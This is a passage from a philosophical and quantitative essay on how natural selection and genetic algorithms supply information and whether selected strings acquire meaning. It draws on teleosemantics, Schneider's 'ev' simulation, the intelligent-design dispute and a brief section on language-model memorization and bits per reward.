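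With a single fox, the strings have nothing of this kind to correlate with. Suppose instead that the engineer runs many populations, half against a fox that slips past broken lines and half against one that exploits gaps. Strings that begin with 110 become common in the first group but not in the second. Such a string carries information about which fox its ancestors faced, and it has spread because a heavy weight on keeping in line suits that fox. Shea's conditions would give it a content, roughly "this fox gets past broken lines". (The decoder did not evolve, so the engineer's design has to stand in for the consumer's evolutionary function.)

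If the engineer moves the string to the second group and it loses, we can explain the loss by saying that the string contained false information about its opponent. We couldn't explain the same loss that way for a duplicate produced by coin tosses, because it would contain no information about an opponent. The string's history therefore helps explain why it fits or fails to fit its surroundings.

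Stotz and Griffiths accept that history can explain why organisms contain useful information. To explain development itself, they prefer what Griffiths calls adaptive information, which is roughly Shea's account without the history. A cause carries adaptive information if it correlates with something in the environment and affects development in a way that suits the organism to that environment. One difficulty is that a correlation requires more than one case, so whether a newly mutated string carries adaptive information depends on which other strings and foxes we count with it. For a copied string, its ancestry suggests which ones to count.

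The transmission sense avoids the problem of the new mutation if the function belongs to strings in general and not to each sequence. The engineer set up every string to fix the weights, so any string, even one that has just arisen by mutation, narrows 512 possible settings to one, which is nine bits of information. Bergstrom and Rosvall make a similar case for DNA, which is compact, stable and easy to copy, and so looks as if its function is to store and transmit information.

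Bergstrom and Rosvall do not count everything that a scientist can learn from sequences as transmitted information. Geneticists compared many genomes and found signs of recent selection on a variant near the gene that lets European adults digest milk. Bergstrom and Rosvall call these signs the smoke from the fire of natural selection, because no individual can read them in its own genome and their function is not to inform anyone. Similarly, an engineer who compares a population of strings may discover which bits selection has recently favoured, but no single string transmits this to the computer.

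The transmission sense leaves out meaning. Bergstrom and Rosvall describe an experiment in which a fly's visual neuron conveyed about 80 bits per second about a moving pattern. The experimenters measured how much the neuron's activity varied overall and subtracted the variation that remained when they replayed the same movement. They did not need to know which features of the movement the neuron encoded. Similarly, an engineer could measure how much the bits affect the moves in Fox and Geese without finding out that the bits concern lines and gaps.

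## Calculating how much information selection supplies

Around 1960, Maynard Smith had the idea of measuring evolution in bits. A DNA base is one of four alternatives, so specifying it takes two bits. Maynard Smith suggested that removing the worse half of a population adds one bit, so two halvings are enough to specify a base. Harsher selection adds more bits. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post, describes two parents with sixteen children, of whom two survive, and counts this one-in-eight survival as −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits per generation.

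Maynard Smith wanted an answer to people who announce that evolution has not had enough time, but never say how much more time it would need. He allowed 5,000 million years, with an average of 20 generations a year because our ancestors were microbes for most of that time, and concluded that selection could have programmed the genome "ten times over". He does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct for the human genome:

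Supplied: 5 × 10⁹ years × 20 generations a year × 1 bit = 10¹¹ bits

Needed: 3 × 10⁹ bases × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

Ratio: 10¹¹ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 17

Five billion years is longer than the Earth has existed, but four billion still gives a ratio of 13, so his figure is about right on his own assumptions. His assumption that a lineage can accumulate bits indefinitely is weak. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million bases, which hold some 9 million bits. At one bit per generation and 20 generations a year, selection would fill that genome in under half a million years, and after that it could only maintain or replace what was there. The genome therefore could not have held most of the 10¹¹ bits. Maynard Smith pointed out a different problem, which is that evolution seldom starts from a random sequence. It usually copies a working gene and then alters the copy.

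*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) gives a more cautious estimate. Kimura defined the genetic information in an organism as the negative logarithm of the probability that its genes would come together by chance. He showed that this quantity grows in proportion to the "substitutional load", the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. He put the load at 0.199 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.29 bits, per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, he estimated a total on the order of 10⁸ bits. (One generation a year would give 1.4 × 10⁸.) A total of 10⁸ bits is about a sixtieth of what the human genome could hold.

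### Breeding as a way of sending messages

Both estimates count the information that selection adds but not what mutation destroys. The computer scientist Chris Watkins asked how much information a population can hold once these gains and losses are in balance. In *The Design of Genetic Codes*, he imagines a geneticist, Alice, who is in prison and can communicate only by breeding fruit flies. On an agreed day she releases her flies, and her friend Bob catches one and reads its genome. Her message is her selection policy, the rule she uses to choose which flies breed. The most information she can send is the channel capacity of selective breeding. If she can reliably produce *M* distinct varieties, she can send at least log₂ *M* bits.

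An engineer who could reliably breed any of the 512 strings in Fox and Geese could send 9 bits. If she can only choose between rewarding trapped foxes and rewarding long games, she can send at most 1 bit, even though the string still has nine positions.

Watkins applied the idea to a simple genetic algorithm. The breeder picks an ideal string of *L* bits and in every generation keeps the half of the population that matches it best. Mutation flips each bit with probability *U*. With thorough crossover, selection improves the average match by roughly one standard deviation per generation. If *p* is the fraction of bits that match, the gains and losses balance when

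2*U*(*p* − ½) = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*L*)

For long strings, this makes the capacity about 0.18/*U*². A mutation rate of one in a hundred allows about 1,800 bits, and a rate of one in a thousand allows 180,000. Without crossover, the capacity under the same halving rises only in proportion to 1/*U*, so a tenfold drop in mutation allows ten times as much information instead of a hundred times. According to the forum post, a simulation by Wei Dai with crossover and halving also showed the inverse-square relationship.

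In this scheme, the breeder is the sender, and the information in the string is about the breeder's policy. That does not fit easily with Maynard Smith's phrase "programmed by selection, and not by the engineer", since the engineer chooses the fitness function. But an engineer who wants a good player of Fox and Geese usually doesn't know the ideal string in advance, whereas Alice starts with a message and Watkins's breeder starts with the ideal string.

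### A limit that depends on population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define genetic information by comparing two sets of possible histories. In one, selection acts. In the other, everything is the same except that survival is a matter of luck. If *φ*(*g*) is the probability of finding genotype *g* without selection and *ψ*(*g*) the probability with it, the information is

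*D* = Σ *ψ*(*g*) log₂ [*ψ*(*g*)/*φ*(*g*)]

When selection makes no difference, *D* is zero. If it fixes *n* DNA bases exactly and leaves the rest to chance, *D* is 2*n* bits, in agreement with Maynard Smith.

They measure the cost of selection by how unequally the members of a population reproduce. If *x* is the share of the population with a given genotype, and *w* its number of offspring relative to the average, the cost is *C* = Σ *x* *w* log₂ *w*. When the better half of the population has two offspring each and the worse half none, *C* = ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Maynard Smith's one bit per halving is therefore the cost of selection on this measure. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information gained in a generation can be as much as *N* times the average cost, where *N* is the size of the population, or 2*N* times if both parents of each offspring have come through selection. (The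 theorem concerns the information in the make-up of the whole population, which is never less than the information in a genotype drawn from it.)

The factor of *N* comes from weak selection. Suppose a useful mutation appears in one member of a population of 100. By luck alone, it has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone. A breeder can make it certain to spread by letting only that individual reproduce, which supplies log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6 bits. If she only slightly raises its chance of spreading, she gains far less information, but up to 100 bits for each bit of cost. Kimura's limit was so strict because his calculation left out chance, and therefore the possibility of improving a mutation's odds at low cost.

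The difference changes the conclusion about time. With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents and an average selection cost of 0.03 bits, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be 6 × 10⁸ bits, or a tenth of the human genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed. For comparison, they cite an estimate that less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection.

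They also simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 positions in the genome, each of which could hold a better or a worse variant. Weak selection, amounting to only 0.0012 bits per generation, maintained 88 bits of information. These bits were spread across all 1,000 positions rather than stored in a particular 88. Each position held about 0.088 bits, which means it had the better variant roughly two times in three, so none was firmly set.

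The natural measure of a genetic algorithm's effort is the number of strings the computer has to score. If the algorithm keeps the better half and copies it without crossover, the bound of *N* bits per generation is one bit per string scored.

### Functional information

All these measures depend on how selection took place. The biologist Jack Szostak proposed one in 2003 that does not. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, with Szostak among them, define the functional information for a given level of performance as

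*I* = −log₂ *F*

where *F* is the fraction of all possible strings that perform at least that well. The four-bit strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma are few enough to count. Against the grudger and the constant defector, they give the following values:

| Points required | Strings that earn them | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 8 of 16 | 1 bit |
| 21 or more | 4 of 16 | 2 bits |
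| 23 | 2 of 16 | 3 bits |

Picking out TIT FOR TAT itself takes 4 bits, but earning 23 points takes only 3, because the string 1000 earns them too.

Hazen and colleagues considered ten-letter messages that would bring a fire engine to roughly the right place, such as FIREONMAIN. Allowing for misspellings, they guessed that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would work, which makes the functional information about 37 bits. They also studied Avida, a computer world of small self-copying programs. About one in a thousand random programs of around 100 instructions could perform at least one logical or arithmetical operation, so the functional information for this ability is about 10 bits. When they plotted functional information against the number of times a program performed an operation, the curve had sudden gaps that reappeared in every run. They suggested that the programs fall into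 separate families of solutions, each with its own maximum.

A string's functional information depends on the chosen function. An RNA molecule that speeds up one reaction has positive functional information for that reaction and none for most others. Functional information also depends on the full set of alternatives, but not on how the string arose, so a string produced by coin tosses has exactly as much as an identical string that evolved.

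Suppose a 20-bit string wins if its first ten bits are all 1s. The other ten bits can be anything, so 1,024 of the 1,048,576 strings win, and winning takes −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits. In a large random population, about one string in 1,024 already wins. Each halving can at most double the winners' share, so if the computer copies strings exactly, it needs at least ten halvings to make every string a winner.

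Crossover can supply more than one bit per halving. Suppose the fitness function gives one point for each 1 among the first ten bits. Two strings with 1s in different places can then produce a winner even if neither parent is one. By a rough calculation, about six halvings are enough in a large population with thorough crossover. The limit of one bit per halving therefore holds when strings are only copied and discarded, but not in general.

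### The binding sites in "ev"

In *Evolution of biological information* (2000), the biologist Thomas Schneider used a simulation called "ev" to test whether selection could build up a predicted amount of information from random sequences. The simulation imitates the evolution of binding sites, the short stretches of DNA to which a control protein attaches. Each of its 64 "organisms" starts with a random genome of 256 bases. One part of the genome encodes the recognizer, a table of numbers that stands in for the protein. A stretch of six bases counts as a site if the recognizer gives it a score above a threshold, which the genome also encodes. The program picks 16 positions that the recognizer ought to accept and keeps them fixed throughout the run.

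An organism makes a mistake whenever its recognizer misses one of these positions or accepts another. In each generation, the half with the fewest mistakes replaces the other half, except where they are tied, and every organism receives one random mutation. Finding 16 positions among 256 takes log₂(256/16) = 4 bits per site, so Schneider predicted that the sites would come to contain about that much information. He measured it by how alike the sites were. A position within the site contributes 2 bits if all 16 sites have the same base there, 1 bit if they are evenly split between two bases, and nothing if all four bases are equally common. A site has six bases, so it could hold up to 12 bits.

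The sites began with almost no information. After 704 generations, one organism made no mistakes, and the information then hovered around 4 bits per site. Sixteen sites with 4 bits each hold 64 bits in total, well below the 704 bits that Maynard Smith's rule would allow for 704 halvings. When Schneider switched off selection, the information decayed with a half-life of 61 generations. *Does the information always increase in Ev runs?* (2003) reports 100 runs with different random starts. After 2,000 generations, the sites contained between 2.3 and 5.2 bits, with a mean of 3.8.

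The result is reliable for the simulation but less so for cells. *A reexamination of information theory-based methods for DNA-binding site identification* points out that "ev" treats each stretch of DNA as either recognized or not, whereas real proteins bind different sites with different strengths. The paper's results also conflict with the supposed match between the information in the sites and the information needed to find them.

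### Whether the engineer supplied the information

"Ev" soon became part of a dispute about intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer. Stegmann writes in *Evolution and information* that the simulation undermined a claim popular among defenders of intelligent design, that mutation and selection cannot increase information. The defenders replied that the programmer had supplied the information. Schneider's program does contain a list of the right positions. If any 16 of the 256 positions were allowed, that list would contain about 83 bits, more than the 64 that appeared in the sites.

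The mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks, both sympathetic to intelligent design, turned this reply into a measure in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). Let *p* be the probability that a blind search succeeds and *q* the probability that the actual search does. The active information is

*I*₊ = log₂(*q*/*p*)

In the 20-bit example, a random guess wins with probability 1/1,024. If a genetic algorithm finds a winner half the time, its active information is log₂(½ × 1,024) = 9 bits. An algorithm that always won would have 10 bits, and this one has 1 bit less because it fails half the time. Dembski and Marks hold that a search cannot create these 9 bits, which must come from knowledge about the problem built into it beforehand.

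The formula is a reasonable measure of how much better one search does than another, but the result depends on which searches are compared. A blind search that makes 710 guesses also has an even chance of finding a winner. A genetic algorithm that scored 710 strings to reach *q* = ½ would therefore have 9 bits of active information compared with a single guess, and none compared with a blind search of the same length. The formula also doesn't identify the source of the advantage, much less show that a person supplied it.

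Dembski had earlier sought support in the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They show that all search methods, including blind guessing, do equally well when averaged over all possible fitness functions. Dembski inferred that somebody must have matched a successful search to its problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström answered in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007) that averaging over all fitness functions amounts to assigning each string a fitness at random, regardless of the fitness of similar strings. If genomes were like that, changing a single base would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with a random one. Real organisms usually survive a single mutation, so the theorems' assumption doesn't hold for them.

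In the 20-bit example, flipping one random bit of a winning string leaves it a winner half the time, because ten of the twenty positions don't affect whether it wins. Randomly shuffling the scores among all the strings would still leave 1,024 winners, and winning would still take 10 bits. But flipping one bit of a winner would then produce another winner only about once in a thousand times, and the genetic algorithm would do no better than guessing.

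A defender of active information can grant all this and ask who made the fitness function so convenient. In biology, perhaps nobody did, and physics and chemistry simply make similar molecules behave similarly. An engineer's program is different because she chose both the encoding and the scoring, and may well have chosen them to make the search easy. In 2010, Dembski, Marks and two colleagues made a similar argument about "ev". They attributed its success to the form of the recognizer and to the count of mistakes, which rewards partial progress, and showed that a simpler search could exploit both more efficiently.

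What this shows about the engineer's knowledge depends on the scoring. Suppose one engineer gives a point for each 1 in the first ten positions, and another gives a single point for a win and nothing otherwise. Both have specified the same winners, but the first engineer's scoring also shows how to win, and she could have typed in a winning string herself. The second engineer's scoring gives the algorithm no guidance until it finds a winner by chance.

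A person can specify what counts as winning without knowing how to win. Somebody can ask for a whole number between 1 and 8,051 that divides 8,051 exactly, and check any answer by division, without knowing that 83 and 97 are the only ones. The question already determines the answers, but the person who asks it still learns something on hearing them. Similarly, the rules of Fox and Geese, the fox's strategy and the decoder together determine which strings win. Someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the search, but the engineer does, because she knows only that the geese should trap the fox. The computer plays the games to find which weights achieve this.

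"Ev" falls between these cases. Schneider's program specified where the sites were, and its scoring rewarded partial success, but it never specified which bases a site should contain. The recognizer and the sites evolved together towards a shared pattern, which kept drifting after the mistakes had disappeared. The information decayed once selection stopped, even though the list of positions and the form of the recognizer were still in place, so selection was needed both to put the information into the sites and to keep it there. The critics are right that Schneider supplied the criterion and some help in meeting it, but it doesn't follow that he supplied the solution.

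### What a trained network stores and what a reward supplies

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured storage in neural networks by training networks of the type used for language models on random strings of bits. One random string doesn't help to predict another, so a network can beat chance only by storing the strings. The networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (the parameters are mainly the weights). At that rate, a network with a billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, a little over half the capacity of the human genome. Using 32 binary digits per weight instead of 16 raised the figure only slightly, so most of the digits in a weight are not available for storage.

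How fast training can fill this space depends on what the network learns from. Language models first learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, each one supplies at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and less when the network can partly predict it. Later, engineers often have the network attempt a whole task, such as a mathematics problem, and tell it only whether it passed. By Shannon's formula, this verdict supplies at most 1 bit per attempt, a maximum reached when passing and failing are equally likely. The amount falls to 0.08 bits when the network passes one time in a hundred, and to 0.01 bits when it passes one time in 1,024, as a random string would in the 20-bit example. A million attempts therefore supply at most a million bits, which about 280,000 parameters could store. The limit is the same whether an attempt takes ten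 steps or ten thousand, provided the network learns only from the verdict.

The ceiling of one bit per attempt matches the one bit per scored string for a genetic algorithm that halves its population. A few bits can still have a large effect, because they may select among abilities the network already has. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 ways of solving a problem, even if each way depends on millions of weights set during earlier training.

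None of these quantities measures meaning. Morris and colleagues filled their networks with random bits, which were not about anything. Functional information does not require a message or a reader. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* applies it to sand dunes, whose function in this sense may be only to withstand disturbance. In Fox and Geese, the engineer who rewards trapped foxes and the one who rewards long games may need the same number of bits to arrive at the same string, so counting bits cannot show whether the string means something different in the two programs.

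## Whether selection gives the string a meaning

In the string 110010001, the middle three bits, 010, give the rule against leaving gaps a weight of 2, compared with 6 for keeping in line and 1 for facing the fox. Suppose two moves both keep the line, but one closes a gap and the other faces the fox. Closing the gap scores 8 and facing the fox scores 7, so the geese close the gap. With 000 in the middle, the scores would be 6 and 7, and the geese would face the fox. Suppose also that strings with 000 lost because foxes slipped through gaps, and strings with 010 survived because their geese closed them. On the selected-effects definition, these bits then have the function of making the geese put closing gaps ahead of facing the fox, but this leaves open whether the bits also mean anything.

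### From function to content

A selected-effects function sets a standard that a particular case can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a faulty pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Similarly, if a fault makes the computer read 010 as 000, the program malfunctions. Teleosemantic theories try to derive truth and falsehood from this kind of standard. On a simpler theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so it can't be wrong. If crumpled paper blowing down a street makes someone think "cat", that theory implies that the thought was about cats or crumpled paper, and so was correct.

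*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives a general recipe for working out what a state represents. Suppose that a state R leads the system that uses it, its consumer, to behave in a way B, and that the consumer's purpose is to achieve an end E. Then R represents the condition that ensures that B achieves E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is coming, so the call means "eagle", even if passing clouds set it off more often than eagles do. Selection can favour a call that is usually false because missing an eagle can be fatal, while looking up needlessly does little harm.

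In Fox and Geese, R is the bits 010, the consumer is the computer running the rules, B is prioritizing closing gaps over facing the fox, and E is trapping the fox. B achieves E when the fox escapes through gaps more readily than by dodging sideways, so on this recipe the bits mean roughly "this fox goes for gaps". They are false if the fox ignores gaps, even if the geese win because the fox's program crashes. Papineau makes the same point about a thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream and happens to find a pool on the way. Its belief about the stream is false even though it gets water.

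The philosopher Ruth Millikan also defines a state's content in terms of its consumers, as the condition that explains how past consumers performed their function when they used the state. Frogs could not have caught flies without oxygen and gravity, so she needs a reason to exclude these from what a frog's brain represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests on her behalf that content includes only conditions that normally vary along with the representation. If every string in Fox and Geese plays against the same fox, the fox's bias toward gaps is as constant as gravity, so this restriction excludes it. The bits can have content about the fox only if the engineer runs populations against different foxes, which Shea's conditions also required.

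Karen Neander argues that a perceptual state represents whatever the system producing it was selected to respond to. Frogs, for example, snap at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan holds that the frog's visual state represents food, because snapping helped past frogs only when they caught food. Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't detect nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had.

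The bits 010 do not respond to anything during a game, so Neander's theory suits a different part of the program. If the gap rule sets a flag to 1 whenever a move would leave a gap, the flag might mean "gap" on Neander's theory and "way out for the fox" on Millikan's. But the engineer wrote the code that sets the flag, so neither theory applies unless her design can substitute for selection.

### Description or instruction

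It seems more natural to read 010 as an instruction, such as "close gaps before facing the fox", than as a description of the world, such as "this fox goes for gaps". A different fox might make the instruction bad advice, but would not make it false. Geese that left a gap open to face the fox would disobey it.

Papineau's theory of desires comes close to an account of instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a desire is satisfied by the effect that past selection favoured it for producing. By analogy, the geese satisfy 010 whenever they close a gap rather than face the fox. This reading does not require more than one fox, because it depends on what the bits do rather than what they correlate with.

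Hearts are again a problem, since they have a selected effect but do not instruct anything to pump. A defender could reply that desires work together with beliefs. Someone who wants food and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the fridge, and neither state alone would have sent her there. The Fox and Geese program has a simple version of this arrangement. Its flags register which rules a move would satisfy, its weights determine how much each rule counts, and the computer needs both to choose a move. A heart has nothing comparable, but the condition is still easy to meet, since a thermostat has a thermometer that registers the temperature and a dial that sets the target.

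Millikan calls signals that both describe and instruct "pushmi-pullyu" representations. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the splash signals danger and sends other beavers diving for cover. If the engineer used several foxes, 010 would be this kind of signal, since it would both describe the fox and direct the geese. In Maynard Smith's own version, which has one fox, 010 only directs the geese. This suits his argument, which began with the instructions in a handwritten program.

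### Functions that come from learning

Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He distinguished functions that people assign, such as a fuel gauge's, from functions that a state has independently of anyone's purposes. Only the second kind could explain original intentionality. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (1994), he compares explaining thought to writing a recipe. A recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient doesn't explain what candy is, and a recipe for thought that relies on someone's interpretation has the same fault.

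Dretske doubted that evolution was enough to fix what a simple creature represents. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to sediment without oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that their magnets wrongly indicated the direction of safe sediment, or that they correctly indicated the direction of the local magnetic field, and past selection seems to support both descriptions. Dretske therefore required learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed list of signs produces its internal state, so the state is better understood as representing the thing itself. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the animal dies and stops learning.

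Dretske thought a machine could meet his requirement. He wrote to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that people could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start. The functions its engineers planned would only be assigned, but its states could acquire functions of their own as it learned.

In Fox and Geese, the engineer assigned the gap flag its job when she wrote the rule. Suppose instead that she gives the program fifty unlabelled measurements of the board, all with a weight of zero. The search raises the weight of measurement 31, which happens to track gaps, because the geese win more often when that measurement influences their moves. Nobody gave it the job of detecting gaps. It controls the geese because of what it indicates, as in the pattern Dretske described, but it gained that control over many generations rather than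 within one life.

That difference mattered to Dretske, who told Dennett that there could be no innate beliefs. (He later accepted that a state could have content without learning, but not the kind of content that explains behaviour.) Dennett objected that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give a state its meaning, selection should be able to as well. The simplest search of this kind supports him. The computer keeps one string, tries a copy with one bit flipped, and keeps whichever plays better. In memory, this could be a single row of bits that changes in response to results. We can describe it as one string that learns or as a succession of strings that evolve, and nothing in the process favours either description, so it would be strange if the bits acquired a meaning under only one of them.

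The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a different objection. Dretske's account needs a learning period, in which a state acquires its meaning, followed by a period in which the state can be wrong. Fodor asked whether anything marks the boundary between them. For an animal, any dividing line looks arbitrary. In a genetic algorithm, the boundary is the point at which the engineer stops the search and starts to use the winning string.

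### The vending machine

Fodor and John Searle held that artefacts have only derived intentionality. According to the Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, Searle argued that even the symbols in a computer are symbols only because observers treat them that way. On his view, 010 is just a pattern of voltages until somebody reads it as zeros and ones, so a search that rearranges the voltages cannot give them a meaning. Searle could accept that the voltages affect how the geese move whether or not anybody reads them, since one physical state can affect another without being about anything.

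Dennett's reply, from the 1980s, begins with an American vending machine that goes into a certain state when somebody inserts a quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into that state. We call this a mistake only because the machine's makers and users want it to accept quarters. Now suppose that the machine, unchanged inside, goes to Panama, where for some years such machines could not distinguish the quarter-balboa from an American quarter. If the local drinks company chose the machine because it can detect balboas, then according to Dennett its state means "balboa" from the first coin onwards, and an American quarter now counts as a slug. If the machine arrived by accident, its state means nothing at first.

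Fodor and Searle could agree with all this, because the machine is an artefact. Dennett then argued that people are in the same position. Suppose you build a robot to carry and protect you while you hibernate until the year 2401. It has to find energy, avoid danger, deal with rival robots and make its own plans. On Searle's view, those plans get their meaning only from your purposes. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described animals as survival machines for their genes, so by the same reasoning our own thoughts get their meaning from natural selection. Dennett accepted this conclusion. He thought natural selection was a good place for the chain of derivation to end, because it represents nothing and has no foresight.

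His conclusion depends on what counts as derived. On Speaks's definition, intentionality is original if no other intentional phenomenon explains it. If natural selection represents nothing, our intentionality is original even though selection explains it. Papineau similarly holds that codes and computer languages have derived representation because conscious designers made them to represent things, whereas original representation needs natural selection as a "blind" designer. On this view, the robot's intentionality is derived and its owner's is original. The evolved string is harder to classify, because a blind search selected the bits but a person chose what the search would reward.

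### The engineer's share of the function

Philosophers similarly disagree about what gives an artefact its function. Intentionalist theories hold that the function is what the artefact's designers, makers or users intend it to do. Selectionist theories hold that it is the effect for which people have kept reproducing things of that kind. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, argues that each leaves out real cases. People go on making totem poles partly because the poles strengthen a group's identity, and intentionalist theories can't count this as a function if nobody has it in mind. Selectionist theories leave out the first zip, which already had the function of joining two edges of cloth although there were no earlier zips to copy.

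Artiga's own theory combines the two. An effect is a marginal function if somebody with control over the object intends it, or if people have reproduced the object because of it. A paradigm function, such as a hammer's function of driving nails, meets both conditions. He also thinks there is no sharp boundary between artefacts and organisms, and gives the example of roses, whose evolution breeders have directed for centuries.

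On this theory, trapping the fox is a paradigm function of the whole string, because the engineer wants the geese to do it and the algorithm copies the strings that succeed. The engineer also wrote the rules about gaps and about facing the fox, but had no opinion about which should take priority, and ran the search to find out. Putting gaps first is like the totem pole's effect on the group, because the algorithm copied the bits because of an effect nobody intended. If the engineer later works out why the string wins and keeps it for that reason, the priority becomes a paradigm function too.

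So the function comes from both the engineer, whose goal made winning count, and selection, which kept these bits. A follower of Searle could say that all the content is still derived, because without her goal there would have been no selection. But a teacher who marks sums also chooses what to reward, and we don't conclude that the pupil's thoughts about numbers get their meaning only from the teacher. The follower of Searle could answer that the pupil already had thoughts for the teacher to correct, whereas the string depends entirely on the engineer's rules. This is a good answer for the original Fox and Geese, since the engineer's code supplies every reference to a gap. It is weaker for the program with fifty unlabelled measurements, because nobody had chosen measurement 31 as the one to use for gaps.

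### Closing gaps or beating this fox

Even if selection gives the bits content, that content may not be definite. The bits 010 make the geese close gaps, which keeps the fox in and wins the game, so the algorithm copies the string. Every step helped earlier strings to spread, so it is unclear whether the bits are for closing gaps or for beating this fox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar chain in an imaginary antelope. A gene changes the shape of the antelope's haemoglobin, so the animal takes up more oxygen and can graze on higher ground, which improves its diet and its chances of survival. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects.

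Selection does rule out side effects, such as the thumping of hearts. Suppose geese that close gaps also tend to drift left. The engineer can rerun the search with an extra rule that cancels the drift and see whether 010 still wins, which biologists can seldom do with evolution. But no such experiment can show whether 010 was selected for closing gaps or for beating the fox, because the geese beat the fox *by* closing gaps.

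The bits 010 also don't mean "two", because selection could not have favored them over 011 or 100. With weights of 6 and 1 for the other two rules, a weight of 2, 3 or 4 for the gap rule ranks every set of moves in the same order.

Papineau answers the question about chains with an idea from Neander. Pumping blood and circulating oxygen are both functions of the heart, but only pumping is specific to it, since oxygen may fail to circulate because of the lungs. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we divide the larger system into its parts. On this view, the specific function of the middle bits is to prioritize closing gaps over facing the fox, and beating the fox is a function they share with the rest of the string. If the geese close every gap and still lose because their line breaks, the middle bits have performed their specific function. Papineau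 had argued in 2003 that the content of the frog's visual state was indeterminate, but he changed his mind because of Neander's idea. He now thinks the state represents a flying insect, while Neander used the same idea to argue that it represents something small and black.

The descriptive reading also faces a problem of indeterminacy. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, separates two sources of it, using the neurons that help a dragonfly catch mosquitoes. One is the causal path from the mosquito to the neurons, which passes through a pattern of light on the eye. Millikan's theory can exclude the light, because light does not feed a dragonfly. The other is that a mosquito is also small, nutritious and not poisonous, and each of these properties helps explain why catching it was worthwhile. Artiga argues that Millikan's theory alone can't determine which of them the neurons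 represent. Similarly, "goes for gaps", "takes the nearest opening" and "avoids the edge of the board" may all be true of the fox that the winning strings faced. The engineer could add foxes that have only one of these habits, but any finite set of foxes will leave some descriptions that fit equally well.

Dennett thought that beyond a certain point there is nothing left to find out about content, for machines or for people. Artiga considers it a serious fault in a theory to allow several contents where there is only one according to science and common sense. That is a strong objection when the theory is about human thoughts. But a theory that allows several contents for three bits in a board-game program contradicts no firm scientific or common-sense view, so a rough content may be all we should expect.

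### Swampman

The coin-toss duplicate of the string has a well-known human counterpart. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp produced, by chance, an exact physical replica of himself, called Swampman, who behaves just as Davidson would. No part of Swampman has a history of selection, so teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs or desires and that his remarks are not about anything, which many people find incredible.

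Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide to what something really is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water. Papineau adds that teleosemantics is a theory of what constitutes representation in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen and every system that represents has a history of selection. He admits that the theory would be false if a Swampman existed.

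This defence is less convincing for strings, because anyone who tosses nine coins often enough can make a swamp-string. A defender could say that only the setting is accidental, since the decoder and the rules still have their designed functions. Millikan allows new things to inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them. When a chameleon turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, the colour has the function of matching the branch, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching backgrounds. But neither the coins nor random mutations have the function of matching strings to foxes.

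Other philosophers still require a history, but a very short one. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) requires a suitable causal reason why a structure persists, and evolution is only one source of such reasons. In one example, Swampman raises his hand as if to shoo a fly. He soon stops if there is no fly, but if there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. Lalor argues that by then the states controlling his behaviour are about the fly.

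In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea argues that content depends on functions that arise when feedback stabilises behaviour, whether through natural selection, through learning or because the behaviour keeps the organism alive. When Swampman first appears, he has no such functions and so no content. If he reaches for food, eats it, and later reaches the same way because it worked, he begins to acquire such functions.

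The coin-toss string could acquire content in much the same way. Suppose the engineer enters it in a tournament where the computer deletes the losers after each round. In the first round, selection has not yet given the string a function. If it survives because the geese closed gaps, it is there in the second round for the same kind of reason as an evolved string. The difference between the two strings lasts only one round, which makes it easier to accept what teleosemantics implies about the duplicate.

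### A measure without a history

In *Semantic Information, Autonomous Agency and Non-equilibrium Statistical Physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a definition of semantic information that does not depend on history. They define it as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing.

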